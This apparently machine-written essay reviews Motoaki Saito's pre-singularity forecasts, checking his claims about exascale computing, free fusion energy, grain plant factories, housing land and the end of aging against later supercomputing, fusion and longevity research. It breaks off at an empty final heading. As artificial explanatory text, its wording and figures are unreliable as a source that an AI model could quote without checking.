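# Motoaki Saito's pre-singularity predictions on energy, food, aging and work

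## What Saito meant by the pre-singularity, and when it was due

Motoaki Saito (齊藤元章, born in 1968) is a Japanese radiologist who went on to build supercomputers. Between 2015 and 2017 he forecast that supercomputers would soon make energy, food, clothing and housing free, end aging, and leave nobody needing to work or use money. He called this stage the pre-singularity (*zen-tokuiten* in Japanese) because it would come before the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and goes on to improve itself. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to about 2045. Saito came to expect both stages well before then, and at one point he gave 2025 as a likely year for the pre-singularity.

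Saito had a track record in the hardware his forecasts depended on. In January 2010 he founded PEZY Computing in Tokyo, which designs processors with very large numbers of small cores. It is named after the prefixes peta, exa, zetta and yotta, each a thousand times the one before. Sister companies worked on memory chips, cooling systems that submerged whole computers in liquid, and, from June 2016, an AI processor. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) covers a Tokyo conference where Saito spoke on 29 September 2015. Another speaker, Matsuda, said there that PEZY had developed its first supercomputers in eleven months and had then taken the top three places on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by calculations per watt.

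Saito set out these predictions in three books. *The Impact of Exascale* (*エクサスケールの衝撃*) came out in 2015. *Pre-Singularity* (*プレ・シンギュラリティ*) followed in January 2017, and Japan's National Diet Library catalogues it as a retitled abridgement of the 2015 book. The third, *Will Artificial Intelligence End Capitalism?* (*人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか*), came out in November 2017 and is a dialogue with the economist Tomohiro Inoue.

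### What the supercomputers were to do

In the 2015 talk, Saito described the pre-singularity as the world that the next generation of supercomputers would create within a decade. He said science and technology would advance to their limits, productivity would rise without bound, and medicine would free people from every problem of living. Dentsu-ho reports him saying that, taken to the extreme, a nation's power would equal the capability of its supercomputers. He then replaced supercomputers in that equation with artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a person. He also announced a project to fit the equivalent of one human brain's neurons and synapses into 800 cubic centimetres.

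Saito gave a more definite list of problems in March 2017, in slides for a Japan Science and Technology Agency symposium. The slides, *日本独自技術によりプレ・シンギュラリティ、シンギュラリティ実現を目指す、研究開発型ベンチャー企業群の取り組み* (Saito, 2017), list five "grand challenges": energy; food; military and security problems; medicine and the life sciences; and pollution together with natural disasters. Saito took these from China's 13th five-year plan, describing them as the social problems that China meant to solve with supercomputers. He wrote next to the list that solving them would create the pre-singularity, or "social singularity". The list does not include work or money.

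Saito expected an exascale computer to do all this. Such a machine performs at least 10^18 floating-point calculations a second (an exaflop). He compared it with the K computer, the Japanese machine that was the world's fastest in 2011 at about 10 petaflops, or 10^16 calculations a second. An exascale computer is about 100 times faster. Saito thought the ability to run calculations 100 times more complex mattered more than finishing a hundred-year calculation in one year. He pointed out that a mouse's brain would not become more intelligent by running 100 times faster. His examples of more complex calculations were simulating an entire fusion reactor, analyzing proteins, and designing the generation of supercomputers after next, which he thought engineers could no longer do without a supercomputer's help.

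This is partly true. A model too big for a computer's memory will not run on it at any speed, and some problems can't be usefully split into parts. But a machine 100 times faster can seldom handle problems 100 times as complex. Models of weather or plasma, for example, commonly divide space into small cubes. Halving the width of the cubes gives 2^3 = 8 times as many of them, and the simulation usually has to take time steps half as long as well, so it needs 2^4 = 16 times as much computation. A machine 100 times faster can therefore use cubes narrower by a factor of only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. The computation grows much faster in exact simulations of quantum particles. In the simplest case, where each particle has two states, every added particle doubles the computation. Since 2^6.6 is about 100, a machine 100 times faster can handle only six more particles.

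### The loop of hypothesis and test

In an interview with Kentaro Watanabe in the second half of 2016, Saito said he thought AI and supercomputers could be combined into a loop, the mechanism he came to rely on most. The loop was not in his 2015 book. He said he had AI somewhat in mind when he wrote the book, but had not expected it to advance so quickly.

Saito's reasoning starts with the AI of 2016, which was already extracting patterns from data and had beaten people at shogi and Go. He imagined an AI engine about 1,000 times faster that would extract patterns from an enormous range of natural and social events. Comparing these patterns as a whole would reveal new regularities among them, each of which would be a hypothesis. The engine would produce vast numbers of hypotheses, many of which people would fail to understand.

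A hypothesis must be tested before it counts as theory, and Saito's example was gravitational waves. Physicists had worked with the idea for a hundred years, but they could confirm it directly only after building an extraordinarily large and precise apparatus. The first detections, from September and December 2015, had just become public. Perhaps one machine-made hypothesis in 100 would survive its test, or one in 10,000, and nobody can build a great instrument for every candidate. Saito thought an exascale computer would remove this obstacle, because it could simulate a physical space and run the experiment there more accurately than in real space. The AI would propose hypotheses and the supercomputer would test them, most would fail or go back for revision, and the cycle would repeat. He thought this process would eventually confirm even a unified field theory, the single account of nature's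 four forces that physicists have long looked for.

The 2017 slides add a third component, a "quantum neural network" for finding the best of a very large number of combinations. They also describe the supercomputer, like the AI engine, as 1,000 times faster, but Saito does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is the K computer, the new supercomputer would run at 10 exaflops.

### The dates

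Watanabe began by reading Saito's schedule back to him, which had an exascale computer arriving by 2020 and the pre-singularity ten years later. Saito answered that this was already a little out of date because the timeline was getting shorter.

| Statement | Exascale computer | Loop starts | Pre-singularity | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 book, as Watanabe summarised it | 2020 | – | about ten years later | – |
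| Talk, September 2015 | by 2020, with enough funding | – | within a decade | – |
| Interview, second half of 2016 | during 2018 | 2019 | quite possibly 2025 | 2030 |
| Slides, March 2017 | "technically" possible during 2018 | – | – | – |

The funding condition in the second row may be Matsuda's wording, since Dentsu-ho gives it in its account of Matsuda's introduction. The conditions in the interview are Saito's own. He expected his new company to finish the faster AI engine in 2018, so the loop could start in 2019. He also said that the step from exascale to pre-singularity would probably take less than five years, which would put it in 2023 at the latest. The later date of 2025 depended on public understanding continuing to deepen from below while support spread down from the top of the national government. He gave no further argument for the singularity in 2030, fifteen years before Kurzweil's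 date.

China was part of the reason for the hurry. Saito told Watanabe that the country was about to start up three different exascale systems in 2019 and 2020. His slides show China's entries on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, rising from 37 in June 2015 to 171 in November 2016, with more than 300 projected for June 2018.

### The growth curve and the machines

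Saito's dates rest on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that technical progress compounds, which he endorsed in the 2015 talk. He said that performance had grown a trillionfold from the first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, to 2011, and that at the same pace it would have grown 1,126 trillionfold by 2021. These figures assume that performance doubles every year. Forty doublings give 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, and fifty give 2^50, or about 1,126 trillion. The gain in the ten years after 2011 would therefore be 2^10, or 1,024 times.

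The fastest computers fell behind this curve. The first confirmed exascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reached 1.102 exaflops in June 2022. That is about 110 times the speed of the K computer, or a little under seven doublings in some eleven years. Saito's curve had eleven doublings, a factor of 2,048, over that time. Growth has since slowed further, with one doubling in the four years from Frontier to LineShine in Shenzhen. LineShine is the fastest machine of 2026, at 2.198 exaflops according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Speed has increased about 220 times in the fifteen years since 2011, against 32,768 times on the curve. The 10 exaflops that the curve gives for 2021 is still about four and a half times the speed of the fastest listed machine.

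Exascale arrived two years after the book's date and four years after the date in the interview. Two Chinese machines had reportedly reached it too by 2023, but their owners kept them off the TOP500. The number of Chinese entries, 18 in November 2026 according to Xinhua, is therefore a poor measure of what China has. Aurora and El Capitan in the United States followed in 2024 and JUPITER in Germany in 2025. With LineShine, five listed systems now exceed one exaflop, and TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading machines were the same in June and November. Fugaku, Japan's official successor to the K computer, was meant to be 100 times faster. In 2020 it reached 0.442 exaflops on the standard benchmark, about 44 times the K computer's speed, though it passed one exaflop on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic.

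Saito's own machines reached about a fiftieth of an exaflop. Gyoukou, which PEZY and its sister company ExaScaler built for the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology, reached 19.14 petaflops in November 2017 and ranked fourth in the world. Feldman (2017), in *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*, notes that the same PEZY chip was running in three other new machines. The company excelled at efficiency, but at Gyoukou's roughly 14 billion calculations a second per watt, an exaflop would still have required about 71 megawatts. The 2017 roadmap aimed for 60 billion with a 5-nanometre chip in 2020, which would have cut the power needed to 17 megawatts.

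Saito's arrest interrupted the roadmap. In December 2017, Tokyo prosecutors arrested him and another PEZY executive, Daisuke Suzuki, on suspicion of defrauding a government body of subsidies (The Japan Times, 2017). In July 2018, the Tokyo District Court gave Suzuki a suspended three-year sentence for fraud involving about ¥653 million. It found that Saito, who was still on trial, had given the instructions to pad the costs (The Japan Times, 2018).

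Gyoukou left the marine agency's building in April 2018, five months after it placed fourth. PEZY carried on, and PEZY Computing now lists Kazuo Takahashi as its president. Even apart from the court case, the 2017 plan looks optimistic when compared with the company's chips. Saito's roadmap included a 5-nanometre processor with 16,192 cores and 52.5 teraflops. Hatta, Tsunoda and colleagues (2025), who are PEZY engineers and their academic partners, date the company's first 5-nanometre chip to 2026 and list it with 2,048 cores and 24.6 teraflops. They also list the memory bandwidth of Gyoukou's chip as 102 gigabytes a second, about a twentieth of the 2.1 terabytes a second planned in the roadmap.

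None of this settles whether the mechanism was sound. Saito tied the pre-singularity to the exascale computer, so the computer's late arrival could excuse a late pre-singularity. If the count starts with Frontier in 2022, the interview's five years run to 2027 and the book's ten years to 2032. The soundness of the mechanism depends on whether the loop does what he said it would once the computers exist.

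### Whether the loop works

It more or less does in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours and that a computer had checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which addresses a long-open question about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, confirms that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step.

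Saito deserves some credit. In 2016 he described machines that would make attempts in bulk, at a level few people could follow, and another machine that would sort the good attempts from the bad. Ten years later mathematicians have roughly that, though their sorting machine is of a different kind. Lean checks that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it, without running simulations or needing an exascale computer. This is the only test a proof has to pass, so Lean needs no information from outside the computer.

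A claim about nature is different, as Saito's own example shows. By 2005, physicists could simulate the merger of two black holes, ten years before the first detection of one. Their simulations gave the shape of the gravitational wave that such a merger should produce if Einstein's equations are right. They could not show that the equations are right, because the programmers had built the simulations on them. To test the equations, physicists had to build detectors with arms four kilometres long and wait for a signal. A faster computer would have calculated the predicted wave more precisely, but it would not have tested the equations. The unified field theory is even harder to test by simulation. Testing a candidate in a virtual space would require programming that space with the correct laws for conditions that no one has observed, and those laws are what the test is supposed to establish.

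Much of what Saito hoped for relies on well-known physics, including that of fusion, proteins and materials, so simulations can rule out bad ideas cheaply. But simulations have to approximate because of the computing demands described above, and headline speeds overstate how fast supercomputers run many of them. The TOP500 ranks computers by their speed at dense linear algebra, a task that suits them. On a second benchmark, whose scattered memory access is closer to that of many physical simulations, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1 percent of its headline figure, according to Xinhua.

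Approximation matters more when good hypotheses are rare. Saito's own lower estimate is that one hypothesis in 10,000 is sound. If we generously assume that the simulation always passes the sound one and wrongly passes only 1 percent of the rest, 101 of the 10,000 get through, and 100 of those are wrong. A proof checker has practically no false passes, so whatever it passes is a result, whereas a simulator produces only a shortlist. That shortlist cuts the laboratory work a hundredfold, which is very valuable, but people still have to build and run 101 experiments in the real world, at human speed.

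## Free energy, and the free food, clothing and housing that were to follow

Saito expected fusion power to come first and nearly everything else to follow from it. He described this sequence in an article from the second half of 2016, preserved in ゴマボンSHOP's blog post *The future of technology テクノロジーが語る未来 エネルギー、衣食住も無料化* (2021).

According to the article, small fusion reactors would reach the market in five to ten years. Saito said a computer 100 times as fast as the K computer would finish the simulations for a commercial reactor in a few months. Artificial photosynthesis would supply more energy, and better heat storage would let people recover 99 percent of the heat they stored. Energy would then cost users nothing, a state Saito called "energy-free".

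Free electricity would make plant factories, where crops grow indoors under artificial light, cheap to run. In 2016 they produced little besides lettuce, but Saito expected them to produce grain and fruit next, and then germ-free feed for livestock and fish raised on the same site. They would also provide free cotton and silk, and oil no longer needed for fuel would make synthetic fibres free. High-rise plant factories would replace farms, leaving so much land for housing that most building land would cost nothing.

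Shumpei Kumon (2017), a scholar of the information society who summarised Saito's forecasts for a Japanese policy institute, adds that each household might have its own small fusion reactor or photosynthesis device, and its own plant factory for food.

### What a computer can settle about fusion

Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The reactor heats them into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees, and their nuclei fuse. Each fusion produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries four-fifths of the energy. A thick blanket around the plasma has to absorb the neutrons and turn their energy into heat for a turbine.

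Simulation already helps control the plasma, in a way close to what Saito had in mind. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici, Buchli and colleagues (2022) trained a control program on a simulated plasma, then used it to run the magnets of a real doughnut-shaped reactor in Lausanne. The program held the plasma in the shapes they had chosen.

Small fusion reactors are harder to make work than large ones. Zensho Yoshida, who directs the fusion part of Japan's Moonshot research program, said in a 2025 interview that a large enough plasma will almost certainly release more energy than it takes in. A small plasma cools faster because heat leaks out roughly by diffusion. The time a plasma stays hot grows with about the square of its width, so one half as wide stays hot for about a quarter as long.

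Stronger magnets can make up for this. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a reactor called SPARC with a field of 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 tesla in ITER, the international reactor under construction in southern France. Since (12.2/5.3)^4 is about 28, SPARC can aim for a net gain of energy with about a fortieth of ITER's plasma volume.

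Kumon reports that Saito blamed the delays in fusion on governments, whose projects had grown too big. SPARC lends this view some support, but its small size depends on a superconducting tape that manufacturers had to learn to produce in quantity. Its engineers also built and tested a full-size magnet in 2021 before they relied on the design.

Studying damage to the reactor wall also requires a machine. Neutrons knock the wall's atoms out of place and leave bubbles of gas in the metal. Physicists can model this damage, but they can't test the models under power plant conditions because they have no source that produces fusion neutrons at that intensity for years on end. Yoshida describes a Moonshot program project to develop accelerators for such tests.

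The tritium fuel is also scarce, because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. Each fusion reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so a reactor producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms of tritium. Clery (2022), in *Out of gas*, put the world's commercial supply at about 25 kilograms. A power plant will therefore have to breed slightly more tritium than it burns by letting neutrons strike lithium in the blanket, and nobody has yet run a blanket that does so.

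Simulation is still important. Yoshida points out that a reactor on ITER's scale takes more than ten years and trillions of yen to build, so it makes sense to test as much as possible beforehand. But the few months that Saito allowed were far too short. Frontier has had the speed he asked for since 2022, and Japan's own effort is still at an early stage. JST, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, is funding three virtual fusion laboratories and aims for one of them to reproduce past experiments on real machines by 2029. Eventually, all three are meant to do this and to forecast how new fusion systems will behave.

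### Where fusion stands

Saito's period of five to ten years ends in 2026, and no fusion plant sells electricity. Workers are still assembling ITER. In 2016 its managers were planning a first plasma for 2025, but they revised the schedule in 2024. Helion, another American company, began work in 2025 on a plant in Washington State that is supposed to supply Microsoft. The table gives the developers' own target dates, and fusion developers have often missed theirs.

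| Project | Milestone | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | first plasma | 2027 |
| Helion's plant | electricity for Microsoft | 2028 |
| ARC, Commonwealth's power plant in Virginia | electricity for the grid | early 2030s |
| Japan's national fusion strategy | demonstration of electricity generation | 2030s |
| ITER | start of research operation | 2034 |
| ITER | operation with deuterium and tritium | 2039 |
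| Moonshot program | fusion in varied practical use | 2050 |

If the private firms meet their target dates, Saito will have been only a few years off about the first commercial reactor, but he would still be wrong about the price. Deuterium from seawater is nearly free, as are sunlight and wind, but people still pay for solar and wind power because somebody has to build the equipment and connect it to customers.

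Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a one-gigawatt fusion plant costs $5 billion, which is cheap by the standards of recent fission plants in the United States and Europe. If it runs 90 percent of the time, it produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An annual capital charge of 7 percent comes to $350 million, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting staff or the replacement of damaged parts. Faster design could lower the construction cost, but I know of no argument from Saito that it would fall to zero.

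A reactor in every home looks even less likely. A small plasma loses heat quickly, and one powerful enough to be useful would need shielding about a metre thick to stop its neutrons.

Saito's other two energy technologies don't change this assessment much. Citing research at Osaka City University, he described artificial photosynthesis as a way to absorb carbon dioxide and make energy. The process stores energy from sunlight in a fuel, so it has to compete with solar panels. Nishiyama, Yamada, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Photocatalytic solar hydrogen production from water on a 100-m² scale*, tested a related process outdoors and captured at most 0.76 percent of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen. Ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 percent of the sunlight's energy into electricity.

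The 99 percent figure for heat storage is realistic if the energy is used as heat. Large insulated tanks of molten salt at solar power plants lose about 1 percent. Turning the heat back into electricity, which a plant factory's lamps need, wastes much more. With salt at 565°C (838 kelvin) and surroundings at 30°C (303 kelvin), no engine can convert more than 1 − 303/838, or 64 percent, of the heat, and steam turbines convert a little over 40 percent.

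The computers that were supposed to make energy free now use a lot of it. Data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The agency expects them to use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Japan generates about 1,000 TWh of electricity in a year. AI may yet offset this use by improving reactors or materials, but so far it has added to demand.

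### Growing a country's grain under lamps

Saito correctly said that plant factories were unprofitable because their lamps used a lot of electricity and their cooling systems used more to remove the lamps' heat. Electricity use is an even bigger problem for grain than he suggested.

This estimate uses wheat, the crop with the best measurements, and assumes a harvest equal in weight to Japan's rice harvest, which the agriculture ministry put at about 7.3 million tonnes in 2024. In *Exploring the Limits of Crop Productivity*, Bugbee and Salisbury (1988) grew wheat indoors with extra carbon dioxide and as much water and fertiliser as it could use. Under their brightest lamps, each square metre received 150 moles of photons (a mole is about 6 × 10^23) and yielded 60 grams of grain a day. That is 0.4 grams per mole, so a kilogram of grain takes 2,500 moles.

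In *From physics to fixtures to food* (2020), Kusuma, Pattison and Bugbee calculated an upper limit of 3.4 millionths of a mole per joule for lamps that combine white and red LEDs. At that rate, 2,500 moles take about 735 million joules, or 204 kilowatt-hours. For 7.3 billion kilograms, that is about 1,500 TWh a year. Japan generates a little under 1,000 TWh for all purposes, according to its Agency for Natural Resources and Energy.

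More favourable assumptions help only a little. Wheat uses dim light more efficiently, and Bugbee and Salisbury's results imply about a third more grain per photon at the lowest light levels they tested. Harvested rice is also about 15 percent water, whereas plant scientists usually report dry weight. These adjustments cut the total to about 950 TWh. But nearly all the lamps' electricity becomes heat, and an air conditioner that removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity would bring the total back up to about 1,200 TWh.

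Supplying the original 1,500 TWh would take about 190 of the one-gigawatt fusion plants described above, whereas Japan had 54 fission reactors before the Fukushima accident in 2011. Rice provides only about a fifth of the calories in the Japanese food supply. The country's livestock eat about 24 million tonnes of compound feed a year, and growing that weight of grain under lamps would take about 4,900 TWh. Feed crops whose stems and leaves animals can eat would need less than half as much light, but growing the feed alone would still take more than twice as much electricity as Japan uses now.

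Saito could reply that none of this matters if electricity is free, but it would have to be very nearly free for wheat grown under lamps to compete with wheat grown in a field, which gets its light from the sun at no cost. Wheat trades internationally at about 25 cents a kilogram. Even if all of that were spent on lighting, electricity could cost no more than about 0.12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The capital charge on the cheap fusion plant is more than thirty times as high.

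Lettuce is a better crop for a plant factory because it is about 95 percent water and people eat most of the plant. Kozai, Niu and Takagaki's handbook *Plant Factory* (2015) puts electricity at roughly a quarter of production costs in Japan. Labour and depreciation of the building and equipment each take a similar share, and the rest goes on things such as seeds, packaging and delivery. Free electricity would therefore make lettuce about a quarter cheaper. Robots could reduce labour costs, but they would add to equipment costs.

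Indoor farming has done poorly as a business over the past decade. In the United States, AeroFarms filed for bankruptcy in 2023, Bowery Farming shut down in 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in 2025 before concentrating on strawberries. Expensive electricity contributed, but these companies had also spent heavily on buildings and automation to grow salad that competed with cheap produce from fields and greenhouses. Japanese firms have lasted better with lettuce, but none of these companies has made grain a mass-market crop.

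### Clothes and land

Clothing follows the same pattern, except that the raw material matters even less. Cotton sells for under $2 a kilogram, and a T-shirt contains less than 200 grams of it, so free cotton would save at most about 40 cents a shirt. Someone would still have to spin and knit the cotton, sew the shirt and get it to a shop. For silk, a plant factory can grow only the mulberry leaves, which then have to be fed to silkworms.

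Saito's argument about synthetic fibres has a sounder basis. If fusion replaced oil as a fuel, demand for oil would collapse and it would become much cheaper. But producers would stop pumping from any well whose oil sold for less than it cost to extract, so the price would settle above zero. Turning the oil into polyester would also still cost money.

Saito argued that housing could expand onto Japan's farmland if high-rise plant factories replaced all the farms. He said that 17 percent of the country is flat, with housing covering 5 percent of the country and farms 12 percent, so housing could grow to 3.4 times its present area. Land prices would then fall, and many plots outside prime locations would be free.

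The land ministry's figures for 2020 roughly match his percentages, but not his descriptions of what they cover. Farmland covered 11.6 percent of Japan and building land 5.2 percent, for a total of 16.8 percent. But building land includes factories, shops and offices, and homes occupied only about 3.2 percent of the country. The total also doesn't measure flat land, since lowlands and terraces make up about a quarter of the country and many farms are on slopes.

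More land would lower prices, but much of what buyers pay for is location. Farmland in Japan's rural areas already sells for around ¥1 million per 1,000 square metres, so a 200-square-metre plot would cost about ¥200,000. To live there, people would also need roads, water, sewers and work within reach. Japan also has many unwanted houses. The government's 2023 housing survey counted about 9 million vacant homes, 13.8 percent of the total, and some rural owners give theirs away. In that sense, part of Saito's forecast had come true without fusion or plant factories, because the population was shrinking and moving to the cities.

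Even free land would not make a new house free. In the Japan Housing Finance Agency's survey of borrowers for fiscal 2023, people who bought a plot and built on it paid an average of about ¥34 million for the building and ¥15 million for the land, so free land would have saved them less than a third of the total.

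## The end of aging

Saito also predicted an end to aging. He called it *furō* (不老, "no aging"), which sounds the same as his word for "no labor". The 2016 article that ゴマボンSHOP reposted paraphrases him as saying that no aging would become possible, but in the direct quotation he says only that the next supercomputers should be able to explain why one particular woman had not aged. The publisher's summary of his 2015 book goes further and lists "no aging" among the things humanity would gain from exascale computing.

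Neither text gives this forecast a separate date. If Saito counted it as part of the pre-singularity, his interview would place it around 2025. Tokyo Institute of Technology's *Ability to design the aging process* (2021), one of a set of future scenarios, dates control over aging to 2070.

The English translation in the blog post mistranslates *furō* ("not aging") as "immortality". People who don't age can still die of an infection or in a car crash. In Japan, roughly 1 in 2,500 people in their twenties dies each year. If people kept that risk permanently, they would live another 2,500 years on average, and half would be dead within about 1,700 years (2,500 × ln 2).

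### The girl who seemed not to age

Saito's evidence was a woman who at 20 still looked as she had at 18 months. He said she had no genetic or congenital abnormality, and that a faster computer could analyze proteins and metabolism well enough to find the cause. His implied argument is that if a human body with nothing else wrong can go twenty years without aging, aging has a cause that medicine might remove.

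He didn't name her, but the description fits Brooke Greenberg, an American who died in October 2013 at the age of 20. *A case study of "disorganized development"* (Walker, Pakula and colleagues, 2009) describes her at 16, when she had the measurements of an 11-month-old and an infant's brain structure, but the teeth and bones of an older child not yet in her teens. Her telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide, suggested that her cells were at least as old as she was. The researchers concluded that her development had become uncoordinated, with some parts of her body maturing much further than others.

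Saito correctly said that doctors had found no known genetic syndrome, but he was wrong that she had no congenital abnormalities. She had dislocated hips, an abnormally developed brain and a weak windpipe.

His hope had a scientific source. In 1932 the biologist George Bidder suggested that aging happens because whatever regulates growth keeps acting after growth has finished. Walker and his co-authors proposed that a mutation had damaged this regulator in Greenberg. If so, her DNA might lead to the genes behind aging. This was a hypothesis about a single patient, and researchers still needed to test whether such children really age slowly.

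Walker, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Epigenetic age analysis of children who seem to evade aging*, carried out that test on other children. They used an epigenetic clock that estimates a person's age from chemical tags at 353 sites on DNA. These tags change in a regular way over a lifetime. From twenty suspected cases, they selected five girls aged 2 to 11 who met strict criteria, and two other patients who also had Turner or Down syndrome. They compared blood from these seven with blood from 106 other people.

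The five girls had an average age of 6.3 years, and the clock's estimates averaged 6.7. The oldest was 11.3, and the clock estimated her age at 14.5. If aging had stopped at 18 months, the estimates should all have been about 1.5, so the result is strong evidence against a complete halt in blood, though other tissues might behave differently. The result can't exclude a slight slowing, because aging 10 percent more slowly would have made a difference of only seven or eight months at the girls' average age, which is too little to detect in five blood samples.

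*Growth disrupting mutations in epigenetic regulatory molecules* (2019) found a lower epigenetic age in people with Kabuki syndrome, which impairs growth. So the normal readings in Walker's patients are unlikely to mean that the epigenetic clock fails in small children.

Later genetic work also weakened Saito's claim that nothing was wrong with the genes. Walker, Ciotlos and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical and genetic analysis of a rare syndrome associated with neoteny*, sequenced the whole genomes of seven patients aged 4 to 23. Five had new mutations, each in a different gene that helps control the activity of other genes. The researchers could not tell whether the mutations caused the condition.

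The evidence therefore suggests that these girls' development is disordered but their bodies still age. If a computer found the cause, we would know why they stayed small and could not speak. That would be worth knowing for their sake, but it would probably not show how a healthy adult could avoid growing old.

### What computers did for proteins

The protein part of the forecast was much more accurate. In his 2017 slides, Saito predicted that protein analysis would follow gene analysis, and that metabolism would come next. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. By the end of 2020, AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, could predict most of these shapes from the amino acid sequence.

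*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans, Pritzel and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaFold's typical error in a blind competition was 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists had catalogued.

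Machine learning did this without an exascale computer. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together, so the comparison gives clues to the protein's shape. The program learned to use these clues from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Its training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which together peak at roughly 8 petaflops in low-precision arithmetic. That is less than the K computer reached in more exact arithmetic.

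Simulating the folding itself is much harder. Each step of a simulation moves every atom forward by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds), so simulating one millisecond takes about 5 × 10^11 steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't run the steps in parallel. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana, Dror and colleagues (2011) used a computer built for the purpose to simulate the folding of twelve proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, whereas most human proteins have several hundred.

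Exascale simulation has been useful for studying how proteins move. In 2020 Folding@home, a network of volunteers' home computers, passed one exaflop, two years before the Frontier supercomputer did. Zimmerman, Porter, Ward and colleagues used it in *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale* (2021) to show how the coronavirus's spike protein opens and to find pockets on viral proteins where a drug might bind. A Japanese government plan for exascale computing included a similar use, simulating how a drug candidate affects several proteins at once, including ones the body needs, to find drugs with fewer side effects.

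Simulations of metabolism are further behind. Thornburg, Bianchi, Brier and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to 493 genes. A human cell has about 20,000 genes for proteins alone, and aging involves many kinds of cell acting on one another over decades.

### From explaining aging to treating it

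Saito's belief that medicine can change how people age has better support than Greenberg's case. 週刊医学界新聞 (2023), a Japanese medical weekly, reports that many biologists once put little effort into studying aging because they regarded it as random wear. Experiments on yeast, worms, flies and mice then showed that cells' signalling systems influence aging and that simple changes can lengthen life. For example, Kenyon, Chang, Gensch and colleagues (1993) found that a mutation in one gene doubled the lifespan of a small worm.

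Even so, finding a gene does not explain how it causes aging. Progeroid syndromes, which produce something like early old age, are a good test because most of them come from a fault in a single gene, whereas ordinary aging does not. *Insights into aging from progeroid syndrome epigenetics* (Bejaoui, Oshima and El Hajj, 2023) reports that researchers know the gene behind most of these syndromes but still poorly understand how it produces the aging. Researchers identified the mutation behind the best known of them, Hutchinson–Gilford progeria, in 2003. The first approved drug for it, lonafarnib, followed 17 years later, in 2020. It lengthened patients' lives by an average of 2.5 years over a follow-up of up to 11 years. That is a real gain for children who usually die in their teens, but the drug does not cure the disease.

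Partial cellular reprogramming is the most ambitious treatment now in human trials. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could return adult mouse cells to an embryo-like state. A full reset makes a cell lose its specialised identity and can cause tumours, so researchers try to reset cells only partway. In *Reprogramming to recover youthful epigenetic information and restore vision* (2020), Lu, Brommer, Tian and colleagues used three of the four genes and improved the sight of old mice and of mice with a form of glaucoma.

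A treatment based on this work, ER-100, reached its first patients in 2026. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) describes an ophthalmologist in California injecting it into the left eye of a man with advanced glaucoma that April. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the eye, where they work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. This first-stage trial mainly tests safety. If it goes well, the treatment could restore some sight to people with damaged optic nerves, but the results will provide little evidence about aging in the rest of the body.

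Trials of other treatments have had modest results:

- **Rapamycin**, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened the lives of mice by 9 to 14 percent in a 2009 experiment even though treatment began late in life. Moel, Harinath, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, gave people aged 50 to 85 a weekly dose or a placebo for 48 weeks, and 114 of them finished. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, which was the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain.
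- **Senolytics** kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can inflame the tissue around them. Unity Biotechnology compared one with a standard eye drug in about 50 people with diabetic eye disease. In 2025 the company reported that it had narrowly missed the main goal, which was to show that its drug was about as good.

Japan's own program is less ambitious than Saito was, since it would make old age much better but not end it. AMED's *Moonshot Research and Development Program* aims for people to reach 100 without health concerns. Makoto Nakanishi of the University of Tokyo, one of its project leaders, said in 2022 that the aim for 2040 was for everyone to stay healthy up to the maximum human lifespan, by removing the cells that cause inflammation.

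### How long a proof would take

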